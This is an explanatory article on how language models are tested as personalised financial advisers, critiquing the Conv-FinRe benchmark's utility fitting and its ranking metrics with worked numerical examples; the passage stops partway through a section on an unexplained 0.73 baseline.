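# Evaluating language models as personalised financial advisers: ranking by utility and recovering the investor's own choices

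## Two ways to mark an adviser's ranking

Personalised financial advice recommends how to save, spend or invest, taking account of the recipient's circumstances, including their income, their plans and how much loss they can bear. In the last few years, many people have turned to large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for this advice, and researchers have begun to test how well the models answer. One kind of test gives a model a short list of assets, such as shares, bonds or funds, and has it rank them from most to least suitable for a particular investor. The tester can mark that ranking against a formula that weighs gains and risks as the investor would, or against a record of what the investor actually bought. These two standards often disagree, so a model can do well by one and poorly by the other.

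### Language models as advisers

OpenAI reported in May 2026 that more than 200 million people a month were asking ChatGPT about budgets, investments and financial plans. *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the service OpenAI announced at the same time, which lets paying subscribers in the United States link their accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions. ChatGPT can then use their balances, transactions, investments and debts when it answers, but it cannot change anything in the accounts. OpenAI says the service does not replace professional advice.

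Surveys differ on how many people use AI for financial guidance. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, cite polls in which around half of adults in the United States and Britain report using language models for this purpose, and they suspect that this share already exceeds the share who consult a human adviser. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, cites surveys that put use at 54 to 70 percent of investors, while YouGov found only 14 percent among American investors without a current adviser. The figures probably differ because the pollsters worded their questions differently and asked different groups. Having once asked a chatbot about money is a much lower bar than relying on AI tools to invest. Trust is also lower than use. A Gallup study reported in Fox Business' *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools* found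 that 79 percent of Americans have confidence in financial advisers and under 30 percent trust AI for financial guidance.

Some investors still act on the answers. Baldinger studied an American wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant built on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024, and could match each investor's conversations to their trades. After investors took up the assistant, their investment in index funds, which hold a whole market instead of a few picked companies, rose by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual stocks. *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026) reports that investors acted within ten trading days on 36 percent of the answers that recommended buying. In Britain, general-purpose chatbots fall outside financial regulation, but *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, a survey report from the country's financial regulator, the FCA, found that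 about a third of young investors wrongly expect official compensation if AI advice goes wrong.

### Advice as a ranked list

Testing advice as a ranking comes from recommender systems, the software that picks films for a viewer or products for a shopper. Such a system uses information about a user to produce an ordered list from a large catalogue, with its best guesses at the top. *Investors Are (Not) Always Right* (Sanz-Cruzado, McCreadie and colleagues, 2025) defines the financial version as ranking the assets a customer has not yet dealt in by how suitable each would be as an investment on a given date. Some of these systems use only prices, news and other facts about the assets, so every customer gets the same list. Others use purchase records, on the assumption that customers who bought similar things in the past will continue to do so. A language model can attempt the task from a conversation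 in which the investor describes their finances and worries.

Ranking makes models easier to compare. Simple arithmetic can measure the difference between two ordered lists of the same ten stocks, whereas comparing two paragraphs of advice requires a judge. But a list leaves out much of what advisers do, such as deciding how much to invest, when to sell, and whether the client should pay off a credit card first. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* reports that a typical question in the Choukhmane study came from someone with $50 to start with and $25 a month to add, and the useful reply to that person is a plan. OpenAI instead tested its own product on whole answers. It worked with more than 50 finance professionals on the criteria and the grading, and its default model at the time, GPT-5.5 Thinking, scored 79 out of 100. Expert grading covers more of the job than ranking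 does, but it is expensive, and the marks depend on what the experts believe good advice to be.

### Why a purchase is weak evidence

Researchers usually mark a film recommender by hiding part of a viewer's history, having the system rank the catalogue, and checking how close to the top it placed the films the viewer went on to watch or rate highly. Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues note that clicks and ratings have been good proxies for satisfaction in such fields. These proxies work well because a viewer knows by the end of a film whether it was any good, the film stays the same afterwards, and nobody is better placed than the viewer to judge whether they enjoyed it.

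Researchers applied the method to finance by treating a purchase like a good rating and a sale like a bad one. Purchases would be a better measure than profit alone if customers invested intelligently, because they would reflect both which assets are profitable and which suit the customer. Few researchers had checked this assumption. Of the 35 papers that Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues reviewed, only two reported both how well a system predicted purchases and how much money its recommendations made.

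An illustration in their paper shows how a list of recommendations can score very well when judged by the customer's purchases and still lose money. A system recommends five assets and the customer buys four of them, which gives the system 0.87 out of 1 on a standard measure of ranking quality. All four then lose value, by between 3.75 and 12.89 percent, while the fifth, which the customer did not buy, gains 2.32 percent. Someone who had put equal sums into all five would have lost 5.6 percent.

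Investments are hard to judge partly because the result depends on when the investor sells, which the tester rarely knows. Researchers who measure profit therefore fix a period in advance, and the periods in the literature run from days to years. A share can look like a mistake after a month and a bargain after three years. Prices also respond to exchange rates, regulation, pandemics and wars, which the buyer can't control and could seldom have foreseen. Profit is therefore an unreliable sign of a sound purchase, so investors get poor feedback about their own judgement and may repeat an error for years.

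The motive behind a purchase is uncertain too. People buy out of excitement or habit, or because they happened to see an asset. *The Effect of Product Recommendations on Online Investor Behaviors* (2023) measured the effect of visibility on a platform that featured funds with high past returns. The featured funds drew 5.6 percent more purchases than the others, although earlier research had established that past returns are not a reliable sign of a fund's quality. Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues also point to evidence from Robinhood, an American trading app, that small investors sometimes acquire "experience holdings", assets they choose for reasons other than financial return. Such purchases are not necessarily mistakes, but a tester who sees only the record of purchases cannot tell which motive lay behind each one.

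When the investor has an adviser, the advice itself can become one of those motives. Gupta describes an accidental experiment on the platform that Baldinger studied. In December 2025 the company rewrote its assistant's standing instructions to encourage recommendations of specific securities, and in January 2026 it reversed the change. The share of answers that explicitly recommended buying rose from 18 percent to 33 percent, then fell to 6 percent. The share of funds in investors' purchases rose by 8 points under the new instructions and fell by 8 points afterwards. A tester who marked that assistant by its users' later purchases would partly reward it for its own influence. Trading records cannot correct for this because, as Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *ShijianBench*, they contain only what an investor did, not what the same investor would have done with different advice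 or none.

### Return, risk and utility

If purchases are doubtful evidence, a tester might prefer to work out which assets would have suited the investor, which requires a few measures of how an asset behaves. The return is the change in an asset's price over a period, plus any dividends, as a fraction of the starting price. Variance measures how unevenly the return arrived, and is the average squared difference between the asset's daily returns and their mean. Drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low within the period.

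Suppose two shares both start at 100 and stand at 108 four trading days later. The first goes through 102, 104 and 106 on the way, the second through 112, 95 and 101. Both have returned 8 percent. The first has almost no variance and no drawdown, while the second has a variance of about 0.011, or a typical daily swing of around 10 percentage points, and a drawdown of 15 percent, from 112 to 95.

Variance and drawdown overlap but are not interchangeable. A sudden rise adds as much to variance as a sudden fall, and their order makes no difference to it. If a price rises 5 percent on two days and falls 5 percent on two others, the drawdown is 5.2 percent when the rises and falls alternate, starting with a rise, and 9.75 percent when both rises come first. The variance and the final price are the same in both cases. An investor who watches the account every day may care a great deal about the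 difference in drawdown.

In economics, an option's utility is a number representing how much it is worth to a particular person, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. A simple utility function for investing takes the return and subtracts a penalty for risk, weighted differently for each investor. Suppose a fund returned 3 percent with a drawdown of 1 percent, and a share returned 8 percent with a drawdown of 10 percent. For an investor who subtracts a fifth of the drawdown, the fund is worth 2.8 and the share 6. For a more nervous investor who subtracts all of it, the fund is worth 2 and the share −2, so the right order reverses even though the assets are the same. Sorting a list by an investor's utility produces a utility ranking for that investor. This ranking is more personal than one by profit and does not depend on what the investor happened to buy on a given day.

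### What investors do and what would serve them

Marking by purchases rests on what economists call revealed preference, the theory that someone who takes one option when another was available at the same price prefers the one they took. The theory is attractive because researchers can observe choices but not preferences, and because it defers to the person over the expert. But inferring preferences from choices requires that the person understood the options and pursued a reasonably steady aim, and the evidence above gives reason to doubt both for investors.

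A purchase is firmer evidence of what people do, which is a descriptive standard, than of what would serve them, which is a normative one. The two standards nearly agree for films, but they differ sharply for an investor who intends to hold shares for twenty years and then sells everything in a panic after a bad week. The system that predicted the sale is best by the descriptive standard, while the normative standard favours the system that advised against it. Suitability rules, which require advice to fit a client's objectives and means, are closer to the normative standard.

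When the two standards differ, the normative one can be wrong. An investor may have good reasons that a formula made of return and risk leaves out, such as refusing tobacco shares on principle or needing the money next month. Normative standards are also harder to agree on, because someone has to define what serves the investor. Choukhmane and colleagues take their standard from life-cycle theory, the branch of economics about how people should spread saving and risk over a lifetime, and compare the advice both with that theory and with what people do now. Choukhmane told Vereckey that advice from AI still lacks clear benchmarks.

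A model's ranking therefore needs two separate tests. The first is whether it follows the investor's utility, with the assets that serve this person best near the top. The second is whether it recovers the realised choice, the asset the investor actually bought. A ranking can follow utility exactly and still place the purchased asset seventh out of ten.

*Conv-FinRe* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing language models. Each model reads a simulated conversation with an investor and recent market data, then ranks ten large American stocks. The benchmark marks each ranking against both a utility function for that investor and the stock the investor actually bought. The utility function is fitted to the investor's own purchases, so this normative half of the test depends on the behaviour it is supposed to correct.

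## How a utility ranking is inferred from an investor's choices

In Conv-FinRe, investors' utility functions differ only in two numbers, a penalty for variance and a penalty for drawdown. These can't be observed directly, so Wang and colleagues inferred them from the stocks each investor bought. They used inverse optimisation, which starts from a person's choices and looks for the objective that would make those choices the best, or nearly the best.

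Ten participants each completed a questionnaire about their finances, experience and attitude to risk, which Wang and colleagues based on European and American suitability rules. They then used a trading simulator that ran on real prices from the 30 trading days between 6 August and 17 September 2025, gradually buying shares in the benchmark's ten companies. These ranged from Procter & Gamble and Verizon, whose shares tend to move about a third as much as the market, to Tesla, whose shares move about twice as much. The simulator showed participants the return and volatility of their whole portfolio as they bought. The benchmark uses 23 choices from each participant, presumably because the first seven days were needed for the first week of price history.

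The calculation that follows uses only the investors' purchases. Their questionnaire answers went into a scripted opening conversation for the language models to read, so what investors said about their attitude to risk did not affect the penalties they were given.

### From a week of prices to a utility

At each step, the benchmark calculates three figures for every stock from the previous seven days: its mean return, its variance and its largest drawdown. It standardises each figure by subtracting the average across the ten stocks and dividing by the standard deviation (the typical distance from that average). This puts the three measures on one scale but discards their original size. For example, four stocks that returned 4, 3, 2 and 1 percent get the same scores (1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34) as four that returned 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 percent, so a week in which the choice of stock made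 little difference counts as much as one in which it made a large difference.

The utility of a stock, with all three measures standardised, is

U = return − λ × variance − γ × drawdown

where λ (lambda) is the investor's penalty for variance and γ (gamma) the penalty for drawdown. Both stay the same through all 23 steps.

Take an invented menu of four stocks and an investor whose penalties are both 0.5.

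| Stock | Return | Variance | Drawdown | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.90 |
| C | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 | −1.35 |
| D | −1.34 | −1.34 | −1.34 | 0.00 |

Stock A had the highest return that week and was the most volatile. B had a fairly good return with little risk, C fell furthest from its peak, and D earned the least but was the safest. B's variance and drawdown are below average, so they add to its utility, which is 0.45 + 0.225 + 0.225 = 0.90. A has a much higher return but loses 0.67 for its variance and 0.225 for its drawdown, which leaves about 0.45. The investor's ranking by utility is B, A, D, C.

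### From utility to purchases and back

An investor with these penalties would not buy B every time. People misread prices, follow hunches and change their minds, and the fitting procedure has to allow for this. Wang and colleagues use the multinomial logit, a standard model of choice that adds a random amount to each option's utility and assumes that the person takes whichever total is highest. If the random amounts follow a lopsided bell curve known as the Gumbel distribution, the probability of each purchase has a simple form:

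P(stock) = exp(U of that stock) ÷ sum of exp(U) over all the stocks on the menu

Here exp(U) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power U. The investor is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to buy one stock as another whose utility is lower by 1. In the example, the probabilities are 47 percent for B, 30 for A, 19 for D and 5 for C.

To fit the penalties, the researchers work backwards from the investor's purchases. Suppose the investor chooses from the menu above twice, buying A once and D once. If both penalties were 0, the chance of buying A would be 61 percent and the chance of buying D 4 percent, so the probability of both purchases would be 2.5 percent. If both penalties were 1, those chances would be 8 and 45 percent, for a joint probability of 3.4 percent. Setting both penalties to 0.5 gives a joint probability of 5.6 percent, so 0.5 explains the two purchases better than 0 or 1.

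The real fit does this for all 23 purchases at once and searches over every pair of values. It looks for the λ and γ that minimise

−(sum of log P over the purchases) + α(λ² + γ²)

The sum of logarithms is higher when the penalties make the investor's actual purchases more probable. The term in α, known as regularisation, discourages extreme penalties. Without it, λ would be infinite for an investor who always bought the least volatile stock, because every increase in λ would make those purchases slightly more probable. Wang and colleagues don't report the α they used or the penalties they obtained.

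The benchmark scores a language model's answer against reference rankings, two of which use the fitted penalties. The utility ranking sorts the stocks by U. The risk-sensitivity ranking leaves out return and sorts by λ × variance + γ × drawdown, with the smallest total first. The momentum ranking sorts by recent return alone, so it needs no fitting and is the same for every investor. In the example, the utility ranking is B, A, D, C and the momentum ranking is A, B, C, D. The risk-sensitivity ranking is D, B, then A and C tied for last. The three rankings also determine the competing recommendations of three simulated advisers, which a language model receives before it produces its own list.

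### Why the utility ranking leans towards momentum

Every investor's utility function gives recent return a weight of exactly 1, so as the penalties λ and γ shrink towards zero, U approaches recent return and the utility ranking approaches the momentum ranking. In the four-stock example, the two rankings are identical when the penalties are equal and below about 0.2, and B does not overtake A until they reach about a third. Regularisation also pulls both penalties towards zero when the purchases provide little information about them. For an investor with small penalties, the ranking that Wang and colleagues call "rational utility" is essentially a ranking by last week's return. They attribute the resemblance between the utility and momentum rankings to trending markets, in which the stocks with the strongest recent gains often dominate the utility calculation. Trending markets probably explain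 part of it, but the formula would produce some resemblance in any market.

Because the weight on return is fixed at 1, the utility function also cannot describe an investor who ignores last week's returns. Suppose an investor sees the four-stock menu four times and buys each stock once, which reveals no preference. If the weight on return were fitted too, all the weights would be zero and all four stocks would have the same utility. Instead, the fit can only adjust λ and γ to offset the returns as far as possible. Without regularisation, this gives a λ of about 1.3 and a γ of about −0.7. These values imply that the indifferent investor strongly dislikes variance and enjoys drawdown, and the resulting utility ranking puts D, the safest stock, last.

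The published procedure doesn't rule out a negative penalty, which would reverse the risk-sensitivity ranking. With both penalties at −0.5, the ranking meant to reflect caution begins with A and C, the two riskiest stocks, and ends with D. The procedure could infer a negative penalty for an investor who kept buying the most volatile stock because they liked the company. *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization* (Yu, Wang and Dong, 2020) avoids the problem by requiring the investor's tolerance for risk to be positive.

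Even an investor who cares a great deal about return should care about future return, which the past week predicts poorly. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) bases a simulation on American market data and assumes that in ordinary conditions shares return 0.875 percent a month with a standard deviation of 4 percent. Over seven trading days, about a third of a month, the expected return is 0.3 percent and the standard deviation is 2.3 percent. The standard deviation is therefore about eight times the expected return the tester wants to measure, and the ratio is usually higher for a single company than for the whole market. Yu and colleagues instead averaged yearly returns over as much as two decades of prices. An investor who therefore ignored last week's winners would be reasoning well, but an adviser that agreed with that investor could score lower against the utility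 ranking.

### Two penalties from 23 purchases

Twenty-three purchases are a small sample for estimating two numbers. Suppose an investor whose true penalties are both 0.5 chooses 23 times from the four-stock menu. Without regularisation, the usual large-sample formula gives standard errors of about 0.47 for λ and 0.64 for γ. The estimated λ could easily be 0 or 1, which would change the ranking. Conv-FinRe's ten stocks and changing prices probably provide more information than one repeated menu, so its errors may be smaller, but Wang and colleagues do not estimate them.

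Part of the difficulty is that variance and drawdown tend to rise together. A stock that swings wildly has usually fallen a long way from some peak, so buying a calm stock fits a high λ about as well as a high γ. Cha, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data*, set out conditions under which a researcher can infer from portfolios both an investor's risk aversion and the costs the investor attaches to particular assets. Market conditions must vary enough to move the investor between different sets of holdings, and the researcher must fix the scale of the parameters in advance. If two assets always have the same expected return and risk, the researcher cannot separate the costs the investor attaches to each. The weights an investor places on two measures of risk are similarly hard to separate when the measures nearly coincide.

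Cha and colleagues tested their method on invented investors. It accurately recovered their sensitivity to trading costs but only partly identified their distaste for companies with poor environmental or social records. Conv-FinRe has no term for such motives. If an investor refused on principle to buy ExxonMobil, one of the ten companies on its list, the refusal would appear in the fit as a preference about the stock's variance and drawdown.

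An easy way to test how far a fit can be trusted is to invent investors with known parameters, generate their choices, and check whether the procedure recovers those parameters. Yu and colleagues did this for their own method and recovered the known risk tolerance almost exactly. Their test shows only that the calculation works for investors who behave as the model assumes. Wang and colleagues report no such test for a fit to 23 noisy purchases, where even this limited check would be useful.

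Wang and colleagues fit the penalties to an investor's whole record and then use the resulting utility ranking at every step of that record. The ranking for the fifth purchase therefore depends partly on that purchase and on the eighteen that came after it. Because only two parameters are fitted, a single purchase usually can't change the ranking much, but the ranking is still likely to match the investor's behaviour somewhat better than it would on new choices. The simulated utility adviser has the same advantage, since its recommendation at the fifth step draws on purchases that no real adviser could have seen. Fitting the penalties to the first dozen purchases and testing on the rest would have avoided both problems, but the penalties would have been even less precise.

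### Single stocks and whole portfolios

The utility function scores each stock separately, but investors hold stocks together. Two shares that move independently and each have a standard deviation of 20 percent make a portfolio with a standard deviation of about 14 percent when held in equal parts. A volatile share can make a portfolio safer if it tends to rise when the others fall. Participants in Conv-FinRe could see the volatility of their whole portfolio, so some may well have chosen stocks that offset the risk of others they held. If a participant bought a volatile stock for that reason, the fit would count the purchase as evidence of risk tolerance.

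Most of the literature avoids this by working from whole portfolios. The usual starting point is Harry Markowitz's 1952 mean-variance theory, in which an investor weighs a portfolio's expected return against its variance, which depends partly on how its assets move together. Yu and colleagues assume that the investor minimises half the portfolio's variance minus r times its expected return, where r is the investor's risk tolerance. Suppose the only options are cash that earns nothing and a fund with an expected return of 6 percent and a variance of 0.04. The best share to put in the fund is r × 0.06 ÷ 0.04, so someone who holds 60 percent in the fund has an r of 0.4. One portfolio is enough to determine r because it shows how much the investor holds of each asset, whereas a single purchase shows only that the investor preferred one stock to nine others.

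Yu and colleagues tried the method on portfolios run by a trading algorithm with target returns of 10, 20 and 30 percent a year. Higher targets generally led to higher estimates of r, as they should, although some estimates swung sharply in the market turmoil of March 2020. Larger portfolios also tended to receive lower estimates, which the researchers attributed mainly to a numerical side effect. For seven mutual funds, the estimates ranked the funds in nearly the same order as their betas, which measure how strongly a fund moves with the market. But funds are an easy case, because the method assumes that investors choose their holdings nearly optimally. Yu and colleagues selected mutual funds partly because professional managers can be expected to do so. Amateurs who buy out of habit, or because a platform featured a fund, fit the assumption much less well.

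Holdings also reflect forecasts, so a person with 90 percent of their savings in shares may be comfortable with risk or may simply expect a good year. The Black-Litterman model, which professional investors use, explicitly blends these private forecasts into the mean-variance calculation. In 2012 Dimitris Bertsimas, Vishal Gupta and Ioannis Paschalidis reformulated it using inverse optimisation. According to Yu and colleagues, this version works from a single portfolio and treats the parameters as fixed, whereas their own method tracks a risk tolerance that changes over time. Conv-FinRe assumes that every investor's forecast is last week's return, so the fit attributes any other expectation to λ, γ or chance.

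### What the investors thought of their profiles

Wang and colleagues checked the fitted penalties against the investors' own opinions. Financial experts turned each investor's pair of penalties into a short description of that person's risk tolerance. The participants then rated how well the description matched their reasoning and emotions when choosing stocks, from 0 (not at all accurate) to 9 (perfectly accurate). The average rating was 7.8, with little variation between participants.

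This is some evidence that the penalties were not absurd, since a participant who read that they enjoyed large losses would presumably have objected. But people readily accept general descriptions of themselves (the Barnum effect), and Wang and colleagues report no ratings of descriptions written for someone else. A score of 7.8 is impressive if participants would have given such a description a 4, but it means almost nothing if they would have given it a 7.5.

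The experts may also have made odd penalty values sound sensible when they described them in prose. A short description is unlikely to distinguish penalties of 0.3 from penalties of 0.6, yet raising both penalties from 0.3 to 0.6 in the four-stock example changes the top-ranked stock from A to B. The question was about how participants had made their choices, so even a perfect rating would only confirm that the penalties describe their behaviour.

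### Asking investors about risk

Automated investment services, or robo-advisers, usually rely on questionnaires. Alsabah and colleagues describe how Wealthfront, an early American service, asked clients how they would react to large losses in a falling market and whether they cared more about making gains or avoiding losses. They also give reasons to doubt such questionnaires. Charles Holt and Susan Laury found that people accept more risk in hypothetical situations than in real ones, which is also a concern for purchases in a simulator. Kenneth Yook and Robert Everett gave the same investors six standard questionnaires and found low correlations between the results.

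Alsabah and colleagues propose that the robo-adviser instead ask the investor to choose among ready-made portfolios of varying risk. Each portfolio is the best one for a single level of risk aversion, so the adviser can infer a level from each choice and average them. With their figures for ordinary market conditions, and cash that earns 0.2 percent a month, an investor who puts 70 percent in shares has a risk aversion of about 3, and one who puts in 42 percent, about 5. If the same person makes both choices in different months, the estimate is 4. The adviser keeps separate averages for calm, ordinary and turbulent markets, because people tend to take more risk after a good run. Conv-FinRe holds the penalties constant, which is easier to justify over six weeks than it would be over several years.

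In the simulation, the adviser asked five times in each kind of market. The investor's answers differed from the true values by up to 3 in either direction, on a scale from 2.2 to 8.3. An average of five such answers is typically off by about 0.8, yet within two years the adviser's results came close to those of an adviser that had known the true values from the start. A rough estimate is good enough for giving this advice because holding slightly too much or too little in shares does the investor little harm. It may not be good enough for a benchmark, because a small error in λ or γ can change the ranking.

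Wang and Wong (2026), in *PreFER*, point out that a menu offers only a few points on a continuous scale and requires the client to compare several portfolios at once, and that a single noisy choice may not reveal the client's risk aversion. In their scheme, the adviser explains its view of the market and proposes one investment at a time, described for example by its possible gains and losses and their probabilities. The client scores the proposal before the outcome is known and indicates whether it is too cautious or too bold. The adviser treats the score as the probability that the client would accept the proposal, infers the level of risk aversion that would produce that probability, and makes another proposal. Because the adviser has stated its forecast, the score should depend less on what the client privately expects from the market.

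Wang and Wong prove that error-free scores identify a client's risk aversion exactly if the client's willingness to risk a given sum does not depend on their wealth. If the scores contain errors, the probability that the client finds the next proposal acceptable still approaches one with more rounds. Both results rely on a mathematical model of the client, and real clients may not score proposals as the model assumes.

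Asking an investor repeatedly averages out inconsistency but does not correct a mistake they make every time. Alsabah and colleagues assume that investors' choices vary at random around their true risk aversion and are right on average. An adviser that averages past choices can then do better than the investor, and in the simulation it did so even when the investor's own decisions took no time or effort. They add that their analysis extends to people who consistently misjudge their own risk aversion, but the adviser would have to learn the size of the misjudgement from something other than the choices. If someone panics and sells in every downturn, then regrets it each time, the average still reflects those sales. The utility ranking in Conv-FinRe depends on the same assumption, because the fit treats the pattern it finds in 23 purchases as the investor's true preference and only departures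 from it as error.

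## How a ranking is scored against each reference

Suppose the investor in the four-stock example, whose utility ranking is B, A, D, C, bought stock A. An adviser that ranked the stocks in utility order would match the investor's fitted preferences exactly but put A second, while one that copied the momentum ranking (A, B, C, D) would put A first. Conv-FinRe scores the whole list with uNDCG and Kendall's tau, and the position of the purchased stock with mean reciprocal rank and hit rate.

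### Scoring the whole list

uNDCG is a version of normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard measure of search engines. In its original setting, people grade each web page for relevance, often from 0 to 4, and a search engine earns more for a relevant page the nearer it is to the top. Conv-FinRe replaces the grade with the stock's utility for the investor:

DCG = sum over positions k of (utility of the stock at position k) ÷ log₂(k + 1)

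uNDCG = DCG of the adviser's ranking ÷ DCG of the utility ranking

The logarithm gives the first position a weight of 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.5 and the fourth 0.43. In a list of ten, the last position still has a weight of 0.29. The utilities of B, A, D and C are 0.90, 0.45, 0 and −1.35, so the two rankings have these totals:

Utility ranking: 0.90 + (0.45 × 0.63) + (0 × 0.5) − (1.35 × 0.43) = 0.60

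Momentum ranking: 0.45 + (0.90 × 0.63) − (1.35 × 0.5) + (0 × 0.43) = 0.34

The utility ranking scores 1 by definition, and the momentum ranking scores 0.34 ÷ 0.60, or 0.57.

The momentum ranking wrongly puts A above B and C above D. The first mistake lowers its uNDCG by 0.28 and the second by 0.16, even though the utility gap between C and D is three times the gap between A and B. uNDCG thus depends both on the difference in utility between the misordered stocks and on how near the top of the ranking they are. It does not depend on which stock the investor bought.

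Kendall's tau uses only the order. It compares every possible pair of stocks in two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ total number of pairs

Four stocks make six pairs. The momentum and utility rankings agree on four pairs and disagree on two, so tau is (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or 0.33. The two disagreements count equally because tau doesn't depend on where the stocks are ranked or how much better one is than the other. A list of ten stocks has 45 pairs, and each reversed pair lowers tau by 0.044.

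Tau doesn't require utilities, so Wang and colleagues can also use it to compare a model's list with the momentum and risk-sensitivity rankings. But the utility ranking tends to favour momentum, so agreement with either the utility ranking or the momentum ranking can produce agreement with the other.

### Scoring the position of the purchase

The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the stock the investor bought, so it is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of this value over all purchases. The hit rate, HR@K, is the share of purchases that appear among the top K stocks. Conv-FinRe reports HR@1 and HR@3.

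For the investor who bought A, the utility ranking has a reciprocal rank of 0.5 and an HR@1 of 0, while the momentum ranking scores 1 on both. Both rankings have an HR@3 of 1. The utility ranking scores higher on uNDCG, but on the purchase-based measures it scores either lower than the momentum ranking or the same.

Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, compare these measures for programs that fill gaps in databases of facts. They consider hit rate less suitable for comparing models because it gives no credit for a near miss. Under HR@3, a purchase in fourth place counts the same as one in tenth. MRR distinguishes them, but it is much more sensitive near the top of the list. Moving the purchase from second place to first adds 0.5, and from tenth to ninth adds 0.011.

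Neither measure depends on the order of the other stocks. The rankings B, A, D, C and C, A, D, B both put the purchased stock, A, second, so they have the same reciprocal rank and hit rates. But the second ranking starts with the stock that suits this investor least and ends with the one that suits them best, so a client who followed its first recommendation would be badly served.

NDCG can also score purchases, with a gain of 1 for each asset the customer bought and 0 for every other asset. Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues use it this way, which explains how a list could score 0.87 when the customer bought the first four of its five recommendations. The customer also bought an asset that was not on the list. The four recommended purchases give a DCG of 2.56, while a perfect list of five purchases would have given 2.95. The score would have been 1 if the customer had bought only those four.

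When there is only one purchase, this version of NDCG equals the weight of that purchase's position in the ranking. A purchase ranked second scores 0.63, compared with 0.5 under reciprocal rank. Conv-FinRe could therefore have used the same formula for both references, which would have made it easier to see how much of the difference between its scores came from the references rather than the measures.

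### What luck is worth in a list of ten

In a random ranking of ten stocks, the purchased stock has a one in ten chance of landing in each position. The chance that it comes first is therefore 0.10 and the chance that it is in the top three is 0.30. These are the expected values of HR@1 and HR@3. The expected reciprocal rank is the average of the ten possible values:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ÷ 10 = 0.293

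Wang and colleagues simulated the random baseline and got the same values to two decimal places. Hoyt and colleagues approximate the MRR baseline for n options as ln(n)/(n − 1). For ten options this gives 0.26, which is too low because the formula treats positions as continuous instead of as whole numbers.

These baselines vary with the length of the list. In the four-stock example, a random ordering has an expected reciprocal rank of 0.52, so the utility ranking scores slightly below chance at 0.5, even though it is perfect by the investor's utility. *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* (2020) makes the same point about the average position of the right answer. An average position of 10 may be excellent among a million candidates, but it is about what random guessing would achieve among 20.

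A random ranker's MRR will vary around 0.293. Over Conv-FinRe's 230 purchases (23 from each of ten investors), it would have a standard deviation of about 0.017 and would usually fall between 0.26 and 0.33. HR@1 would usually be between 0.06 and 0.14, and HR@3 between 0.24 and 0.36. Scores within these ranges are little evidence that a model can recover purchases better than chance.

### Why negative utilities cause trouble

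NDCG was designed for grades of 0 or more. With such grades, the score always lies between 0 and 1, and a gain of 0 means a page is irrelevant. But standardised utilities average zero across the ten stocks, so there are almost always some negative values.

In *IR Evaluation and Learning in the Presence of Forbidden Documents*, Carmel, Cohen and colleagues (2022) give spam and other harmful items negative grades to penalise a system for displaying them. They explain that the score can then fall below 0, and can exceed 1 if every ordering has a negative total. For example, if two stocks have utilities of −1 and −2, the right order has a DCG of −2.26 and the wrong order −2.63. Dividing the wrong order's DCG by the right order's gives the wrong order a score of 1.16, higher than the right order's score of 1.

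Scores cannot exceed 1 in Conv-FinRe as Wang and colleagues describe it, because the DCG of the utility ranking is positive whenever the utilities average zero and are not all equal. Scores can be negative, as in the four-stock example, where the worst ordering (C, D, A, B) has a uNDCG of −1.22.

Adding the same amount to every utility, so that the lowest becomes 0, removes the negative values but changes the scores, even though the rankings and the investor's preferences stay the same. In the example, adding 1.35 gives B a utility of 2.25, A 1.80, D 1.35 and C 0. The DCG of the utility ranking rises to 4.06 and that of the momentum ranking to 3.80, so the momentum ranking scores 0.94 instead of 0.57. A random ranking averages 0.85. Adding 10 to the original utilities would give the momentum ranking 0.99 and a random ranking an average of 0.98.

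None of these shifts is more correct than the others. In the multinomial logit, the probability of a purchase depends only on the differences between utilities, so adding a constant to all of them leaves every probability the same. We therefore can't tell from the investor's purchases where zero should be. A utility of 0 in Conv-FinRe means only that a stock was average for this investor among that week's ten, and an average stock may be a good or a bad investment.

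Many programs that compute NDCG instead replace negative grades with 0. Gienapp, Fröbe and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Negative Relevance Judgments on NDCG*, object that this discards useful information, since a spam page then counts the same as a page that nobody has graded. In the four-stock example, C and D would both have a utility of 0, so the momentum ranking would score 0.86 and would not be penalised for putting C, by far the worst stock, above D.

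Gienapp and colleagues propose a different scale that runs from the worst possible ordering to the best:

(DCG of the ranking − DCG of the worst ordering) ÷ (DCG of the best ordering − DCG of the worst ordering)

In their experiments, this made the scores more reliable and stable than replacing negative grades with 0, without making it harder to detect real differences between systems. It also removes the effect of the arbitrary zero, because adding a constant to every utility changes all the totals by the same amount, which cancels out. The momentum ranking scores 0.81 with or without the added constant. However, a random ranking averages 0.55, so a reader who assumes it would score 0 will still be misled.

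Carmel and colleagues found that even this scale fails when a system may leave items out, so they devised a version that compares a list with the best and worst partial lists. Their version would suit a financial adviser who can recommend three stocks out of ten, or none. But it would need a zero point that separates stocks worth recommending from stocks worth avoiding, such as the utility of keeping the money in cash. With Conv-FinRe's utilities, some stocks would nearly always count as worth recommending, even in a week when all ten had done badly.

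### The unexplained baseline of 0.73

Wang and colleagues' printed formula for uNDCG uses the fitted utilities without shifting them. A random ranking should then score 0 on average. Each stock is equally likely to land in each position, so the expected DCG is the average utility multiplied by the sum of the position weights. The average utility is zero because it is calculated from return, variance and drawdown, which each average zero across the ten stocks.

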